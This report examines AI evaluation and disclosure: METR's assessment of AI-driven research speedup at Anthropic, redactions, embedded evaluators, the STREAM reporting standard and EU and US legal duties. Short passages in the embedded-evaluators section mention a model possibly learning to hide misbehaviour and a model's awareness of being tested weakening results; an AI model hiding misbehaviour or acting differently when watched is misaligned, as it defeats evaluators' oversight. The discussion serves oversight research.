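Based on all its evidence, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Some of the team disagreed, and METR said that a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work,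 and METR's own tests that month found models did worse where success depended on judgment.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. That share is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

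In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In Cotra's simple model, capability grows through more training compute, at a rate $g_c$, and better methods, at a rate $g_m$. If total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve faster by a factor of

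$$m=\frac{2(g_c+g_m)-g_c}{g_m}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

If compute normally contributes half as much as methods, $m$ is 2.5, and if they contribute equally, it is 3. Cotra suggests about the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share are uncertain. Finding better methods takes labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, progress varies with the square root of labor, so researchers must work $m^2$ times as fast, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

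The result is close to what staff reported, but squaring makes it very sensitive to the starting figure. If the company's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, researchers would need to work only about three times as fast by the same calculation, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An emoji poll is too weak as evidence to show which of the two figures is right.

### What Anthropic redacted

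Anthropic used its right to redact any non-public information to remove most of METR's key evidence. Cotra reports that the redacted material includes a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR could say that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can see mainly the AECI analysis, although METR based its conclusions more on evidence they cannot see.

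Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, because a competitor that learned which parts of research AI had sped up most would know where to invest. But almost any good evidence about why Anthropic is moving faster could help someone else do the same, so this reason could justify removing nearly all of it.

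METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Another expert with the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

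### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments for a year. Its first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025), so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

A later review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on the dangers of automating AI research, and METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Sample size matters because a small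 survey can miss large effects. For example, if none of 20 randomly chosen employees reports a large speedup, up to about 14% of all employees could still have experienced one.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The November assessment later described a similar situation, in which AI mainly helped people do research and showed only early signs of working more independently.

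The February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey. In an updated review, METR kept its verdict but said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers could therefore learn that the published argument was weak, but not whether the full evidence would have strengthened it.

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.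 METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speedup as about two.

METR was right about the wording. Anthropic's sentence matched its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement with this much uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. By Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

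In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes Anthropic had already met that threshold.

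The published figures don't settle the matter. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, so the answer may depend on how strictly "plausibly the cause" is read. METR also compared recent progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower than the fastest sustained rate that the policy uses.

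### The case for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with almost the same access as an employee. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff this kind of access. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious users or competitors. It therefore shows evaluators the information and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and compares their role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

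The terms are better than those of the November assessment, which METR began in August. Anthropic cannot veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The size of the improvement depends on how Anthropic applies the categories. In its announcement, Anthropic also mentions compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and such information made up much of what METR studied in the autumn.

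METR had made another argument for deeper access in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehavior. But it said that if a later model misbehaves less, ordinary testing before release cannot show whether the model has only learned to hide its misbehavior, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, whose awareness of being tested made Apollo's results less informative. An evaluator inside the company can observe a model in everyday work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

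OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's November assessment is good evidence for the approach. Nobody without inside access to Anthropic could have included the unreleased models in the trend or discovered that the private risk report was worded less confidently than the public one.

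### Goodwill, independence and hidden evidence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that comparing METR to bank examiners is badly misleading. Examiners work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR knows this, so it has a reason to avoid conflict. Because Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, people would at least notice if it ended METR's access. They would be less likely to notice if Anthropic answered questions more slowly or declined more requests.

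Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges objects that the free tokens METR receives are worth money, even if METR would never sell them. METR used them mostly for data analysis in the November assessment. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation program, to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes having no proof that the donors meant the money for METR. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on that one grant.

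METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it can't criticize Anthropic. It published an unfavorable review of the February report and disputed the wording of the August one. It may still have been gentler than a stranger would have been, and its admission about the pilot suggests that relationships have some influence. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria emphasize money and leave out the friendships that worry Gyges most.

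None of this helps readers check evidence they can't see. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Only an evaluator with the same access could repeat METR's November assessment. OpenAI's four assessors will be able to check one another's work this way only if their agreed scopes overlap.

Companies have reason to limit who sees what, because every additional evaluator is another place from which secrets could leak. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

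Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them. But he thinks Congress should want to see the full version, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators demand evidence that METR can only request. If they read it in private, Anthropic's competitors would learn little from it, and the public would have a second judgment to compare with METR's.

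## The STREAM standard for reporting evaluations

Few people will see the confidential evidence that METR saw at Anthropic. Everyone else has to judge a company's tests from its model reports, which often leave out basic details, such as how well people do on the same test. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a voluntary standard for these reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. Companies already had a format called the model card, but its template has no dedicated structure for safety tests (*EvalCards*, 2025).

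Seven of the eight authors come from METR, Stanford, the research organization GovAI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and one is independent. SecureBio also makes some of the tests that companies report. The group started from a checklist by one member, Luca Righetti, and 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies commented on the drafts. Five people then tried a near-final version on two real model reports, and the authors revised the wording to make the grades more consistent. They chose chemistry and biology partly because experts agree more about which capabilities would be dangerous in those fields, and they expect that extending the standard to hacking or AI research would be fairly easy.

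### The minimum and full credit

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum and usually some further requirements for full credit, as these examples show:

| Group | Criteria | Part of the minimum | Part of full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer | Whether the sample is typical |
| 2. Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions used | How the company chose them, if it used only some |
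| 3. Elicitation | 3 | Whether the company tested the version it released | If not, how the two versions differ in capability |
| 4. Model performance | 3 | A margin of error | The number of runs |
| 5. Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the company recruited them |
| 6. Interpretation | 5 | What results would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the company registered this in advance |

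A report earns half a point for a criterion if it includes everything in the minimum, and a full point if it also has all or most of the rest. If any of the minimum is missing, it earns nothing for that criterion, however much other detail it gives.

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Six concern human or automated graders, which a multiple-choice test doesn't need. In the fifth group, three criteria apply if people took the test and the other two apply if they didn't. A multiple-choice test with human scores therefore has to meet 20 criteria. These include the five on interpretation, which people grading the report can apply once to the whole report.

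The details must appear in the model report. A company must repeat human scores there even if the benchmark's designers have already published them, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report good enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They give half points because a partial account is still more useful than none.

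### Which scores would count as evidence

Criterion 1(ii) requires a company to say, at a minimum, whether the test could provide strong evidence that a model has a dangerous capability or lacks it. For full credit, the company must also state which scores would count as such evidence, and when and why it chose them. A company can also get full credit by saying instead that the test played no real part in its safety assessment.

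An easy test is better for ruling a capability out than for ruling it in. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has expert-level skill, and that 95% of models with the skill would pass the test, but so would 40% of those without it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill is

$$P(\text{skill}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.60}\approx 0.08$$

If it passes, the chance rises only to about 70%. Passing a very hard test would be strong evidence, but failing one would mean little.

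McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science students without special training score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The company in the example treats a model's score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has that skill, and leads to further tests.

When a company sets its threshold matters because scores often land near it. If the model scores 62% and the company fixed the threshold at 60% beforehand, it has to keep testing. If the company chose the threshold after seeing the score, it could pick 65%, probably with a plausible justification, and declare the capability absent. STREAM doesn't forbid this, and a company that discloses that it chose the threshold afterwards can still get full credit, though readers will know to discount the result.

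Criterion 6(ii) applies the same idea to the company's overall conclusion. The report must state what combination of evidence would have led to a higher risk rating. For full credit, it must also state whether the company registered those conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body.

### Rewriting an entry so that readers can check it

Suppose a model report says, "On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model performed below expert level." Readers can't tell what the model scored, who the experts were or how many questions there were. The model may even have refused questions it could have answered correctly.

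The version below adds what is missing, with the criterion that each addition addresses. All the details are invented.

| Criterion | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| 1(i) | This test measures skill at finding mistakes in routine laboratory work. We use it to judge whether the model could help a novice misuse a known biological agent, since novices often lack this skill. The questions are all about harmless work, so the test is an indirect measure. |
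| 1(ii) | If the whole 95% interval is below 65%, we take this as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Experts average more than 65%, and choosing from a list is easier than solving a problem in a laboratory. A higher result would lead to more tests. We set this rule before testing the model. |
| 1(iii) | Sample question, of average difficulty: "Yeast grew in one batch of medium but not in another. What should you check first?" Correct option: how the second batch was prepared. |
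| 2(i), 2(ii) | The model answered all 200 questions. Each has four options, one of them correct. |
| 2(iii) | Two biologists with doctorates at Example University wrote the answer key. Two others checked it, and we removed any question on which they disagreed. |
| 3(i), 3(ii) | We tested the released model with its content filter off. It refused no questions, so we did not try to bypass its safety training. |
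| 3(iii) | The model had one attempt at each question, up to 20,000 tokens, default sampling settings, and no tools or special harness. We chose the prompt, printed below, after trying five on practice questions. |
| 4(i), 4(ii) | It scored 52% in a single run (95% interval 45% to 59%). |
| 4(iii) | With web search it scored 57% (50% to 64%), its highest score in any setup. We searched its training data and found none of the questions. |
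| 5(i-a), 5(i-b) | We recruited 24 biologists with doctorates through three universities. They averaged 72% on the same questions (67% to 77%). |
| 5(i-c) | They had eight hours and web access but no AI tools, and spent about two minutes on each question. We paid a bonus for high scores. |
| 6(i), 6(ii) | We conclude from this test that the model lacks expert-level skill and needs no extra safeguards. We would have raised its risk rating if its interval had reached 65% on this test and a follow-up test had agreed. We filed these conditions with a government institute before testing. |
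| 6(iii) | Better tools could add five points within six months, which would bring the interval above 65%. We will therefore test again in three months. Our next model may cross the threshold. |
| 6(iv), 6(v) | Safety staff had ten working days to study the results before release. One of the six thought the questions were too unlike real misuse, and an outside biologist reviewed the objection. |

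Readers can now check whether the company followed its own rule. By the standard formula, a score of 57% on 200 questions has a margin of about 7 points, so the reported interval is correct and its upper end is just below the threshold. With 50 questions, the margin would have been about 14 points, and the company could not have ruled the capability out. Readers can also question the company's choices, such as whether harmless questions are a good guide to dangerous work. They still can't repeat the test unless the company shares the questions.

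### How three real reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded separately, and then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to dispute the results.

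Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion. Individual entries met far fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The best entry for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19.

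Some omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in OpenAI's report, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended version, which it published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

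The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. The Opus 4 report included a private 33-question test but gave no sample questions. Even with excellent questions, a test that short has a margin of error of up to 17 points.

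These grades describe early practice, since all three reports came out before STREAM. Reed and colleagues also picked companies that already disclosed a lot. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to grade.

There is little evidence so far that companies have adopted the standard, and there appears to be no second version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of company reports from that November, notes that an Anthropic system card includes thresholds for ruling capabilities in or out. But Anthropic had already given thresholds for individual tests in the Opus 4 report, so STREAM was probably not the reason it included them.

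Omissions are common in other fields too. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* collects published benchmark results and finds that 78% lack at least one applicable detail of the setup. The details most often missing are the limit on output length and the settings for how the model chooses its words.

### Audit Cards, the Canadian principles and NIST's draft

STREAM's reporting criteria include the affiliations of the people who wrote and graded a test, but not how the company chose or paid its outside evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting this in an audit card, which also describes the auditors' expertise and background, what they tested and how, their access and resources, and any independent review. The card should also state what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model, and how readers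 can request corrections.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen reports scored 0 on selection and payment, including all those from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. Independent evaluators were therefore no better than companies at explaining their own position. METR's more recent statements about free tokens and access are the kind of disclosure an audit card requires.

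*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), presents the Canadian AI Safety Institute's principles. Under these principles, every evaluator should state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also give confidence intervals for almost all results, a recommendation that is in STREAM but not in OpenAI's list of six reporting items.

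The principles are most useful on what to keep secret and from whom. ISED recommends giving the public enough to understand a result but nothing that would help an attacker. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more, and the developer may need full details of any weakness to fix it. ISED also recommends keeping a large share of test questions private, because a developer could use published ones to generate similar training material. Unlike STREAM, the principles don't require evaluators to say which scores would have changed their conclusion.

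The current US guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers more of the evaluation process than STREAM. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 as a draft for comment, and no final version appears to have come out. The draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The first two can help an evaluator avoid a bad test, which STREAM only helps readers recognize. Princeton's comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urges the agency to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy, because a model with a good average score can still be too inconsistent to depend on.

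Another NIST document, AI 800-3, advises evaluators to state the statistical model behind their analysis. The agency is also taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help on a task with people who don't. STREAM's first version doesn't cover these studies, although they can come closer to real misuse than a benchmark does. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on them, based on interviews with people who have run them. One problem is that participants who are supposed to work without AI can use it at home.

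AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of the government institutes, also falls short of the STREAM standard. It gives advice on automated tests but not on how to interpret the results, so a company could follow it closely without stating what score it would have found concerning.

### Objections to STREAM

Detailed entries take time to write, and companies release models on tight schedules. McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM mainly asks companies to describe work they have already done, and that many criteria take only a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template that they hope will save time. Their reply seems right for most criteria, but human comparisons can be expensive. In one of their sample passages, 15 experts are each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses.

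A company can leave out the human comparison if it explains why one would be impractical or uninformative and offers another reference point, such as an earlier model's score. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model is compared only with the last, capability can reach a dangerous level without any single step looking alarming.

Publishing a test in detail could help someone misuse a model. STREAM therefore lets a company black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. A company can also withhold other sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body and the report includes that body's statement about them. Readers can't check those details themselves, so they have to rely on the statement.

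ISED warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the company developed the test. This makes an empty answer easier to spot. But every criterion is worth one point, so a company can still raise its total by adding easy details while leaving out its thresholds. Some requirements also apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't tell when a company has ignored one of these.

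A complete report can also describe a bad test or contain false statements. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades only the reporting, that a report can satisfy it even if the tests are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use it directly to judge whether a model is safe. They argue that full disclosure lets outsiders find the flaws. This works for a poor method, such as a test with too few questions, because the report contains the evidence.

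A reporting standard works much less well against a false score. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about companies that vouch for their own products. A carmaker could fill in every field of a reporting form and still give rigged figures. Registering thresholds in advance would stop an AI company from moving them later, but it wouldn't stop the company from reporting 52% when the model had scored 70%. Someone outside the company would have to see the original records or rerun the test to catch that.

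## What the law requires developers to disclose

A regulator could catch a false score by demanding the original records or rerunning the test. The European Commission has had the legal power to do both since August 2, 2026, for companies that offer AI models in the European Union. California and New York rely more on what companies report about their own safety work, and the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

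| Rules | Who has duties | What they disclose, and to whom | Outside evaluation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Developers that put one on the EU market | Documentation to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the model; a public summary of training content | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed to be risky because training took over 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Also test results and serious incidents, to the Commission | Required only by a voluntary code, with exceptions | The same |
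| California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plans and model reports to the public; incidents to the state | Not required, but large developers must describe any | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | Safety plans to the public; incidents to the state | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
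| June 2026 executive order | Nobody; developers of models that pass a classified threshold may take part | Early access, to the federal government | By the government, if the developer agrees | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Audit findings, to a committee of the company's own board | Pledged | None |

### The EU's documentation form

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act's preamble treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead use training compute, with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models that generate language, images or video.

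Under Article 53 of the Act, developers of these models must document how they trained and tested them and what the results were. The documentation must include at least the information listed in Annex XI, such as the model's architecture and number of parameters. Developers who release a model under a free license and publish its parameters and architecture don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

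Most developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Businesses that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
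| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | The same | The same |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sees a developer's answers only if it requests them. Each request must state its legal basis and ask only for what the office needs. National authorities must request answers through the AI Office. Businesses that build on the model get the answers meant for them without asking. The regulators must keep the answers confidential, so the public sees only what the developer chooses to publish.

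The ranges are too wide for a business to learn much about the largest models. The top range is "more than 1 trillion parameters", which covers Li's whole interval for the size of GPT-5.5. The AI Office could ask for the exact figure but couldn't share it with anyone else.

The form also has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. A mixture-of-experts model with 650 billion parameters would fall in the same range as a dense model of that size, even if it used only 30 billion for each token. A developer could explain the difference in the 100 words the form recommends for design specifications, but only regulators can see that field.

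The form has no field for test results, even though Article 53 requires developers to give businesses a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. A size range and a 20-word description of the architecture can't provide that understanding. The form is a good record of how a developer built a model, but most of the evidence about what the model can do has to come from elsewhere.

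### Model reports and outside evaluators

The Act imposes more duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Annex XI requires them to document the results, the scoring criteria and the methods for finding a model's limitations. Where applicable, they must also explain how the system's software components fit together, an explanation that could cover the harness as well as the model.

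For these developers, the Code has a safety and security chapter. A company that signs it agrees to send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report must justify the decision to release and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is similar to STREAM's requirement to state what would have changed the conclusion. Companies must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only flattering examples, but five samples are too few to check a score.

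Companies have to publish few of these details. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they should publish high-level summaries of their model reports when needed to reduce risks, and models that are "similarly safe or safer" can be exempt. Companies must keep detailed records for at least ten years, so a regulator could still examine a claim long after the model has left the market.

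The Act doesn't require outside testing of a model, but the Code does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified, independent evaluators must assess the model for systemic risk unless it is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't specify what access is adequate in a particular case.

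The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few qualified evaluators. A company might search honestly and find none available, and the Code would then let it release the model without an outside evaluation.

A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter. Companies that don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way. Companies have some incentive to sign, because the Commission must take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

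### The Commission's powers

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for violating them until August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Commission's first tool is a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

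*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can demand the model's parameters, its source code or any access the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to turn off logging that would track the evaluation. This makes it harder for the company to learn the questions and train a later model on them, an advantage developers had gained from private testing on Chatbot Arena. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the test, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must run.

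The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to weigh METR's free tokens and confidentiality agreements before appointing it. The rules don't automatically exclude experts with such ties. That is probably sensible, because most people who know how to test these models have worked with the companies that make them.

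Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company could therefore be fined for giving a false score in a reply to the Commission, even if its model was not dangerous. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

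Fines take time, because the company gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, it can keep a model off the market in the meantime.

The public may still not see the evidence, because the Commission must protect business secrets in its files, much as METR had to leave out what Anthropic redacted. Unlike with METR, a company risks a fine if it refuses or ends the Commission's access.

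### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies' revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

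Any covered developer that releases a new model of this size must publish a transparency report with basic information such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by reporting that none were. An earlier California bill would have required yearly audits by an outside firm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

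Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This is one of the few rules that apply to a model before the public can use it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

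A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. For a company of that size, bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

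New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The fines are also higher for repeated violations.

Both laws concern catastrophic risk. A company that advertises a score of 80% on a coding test doesn't have to tell either state which harness it used, how many attempts the model had or whether it tested the version on sale. General laws against false advertising might apply, but they don't require a company to publish its methods in advance.

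### Federal rules in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told officials to create a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

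Major AI companies agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public doesn't know the thresholds, which models they cover or which "trusted partners" get early access. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a model's release whether it passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested.

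The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says it amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that any company with a relevant model will take part "if you know what is good for you". If they are right, developers face a requirement whose terms outsiders cannot read.

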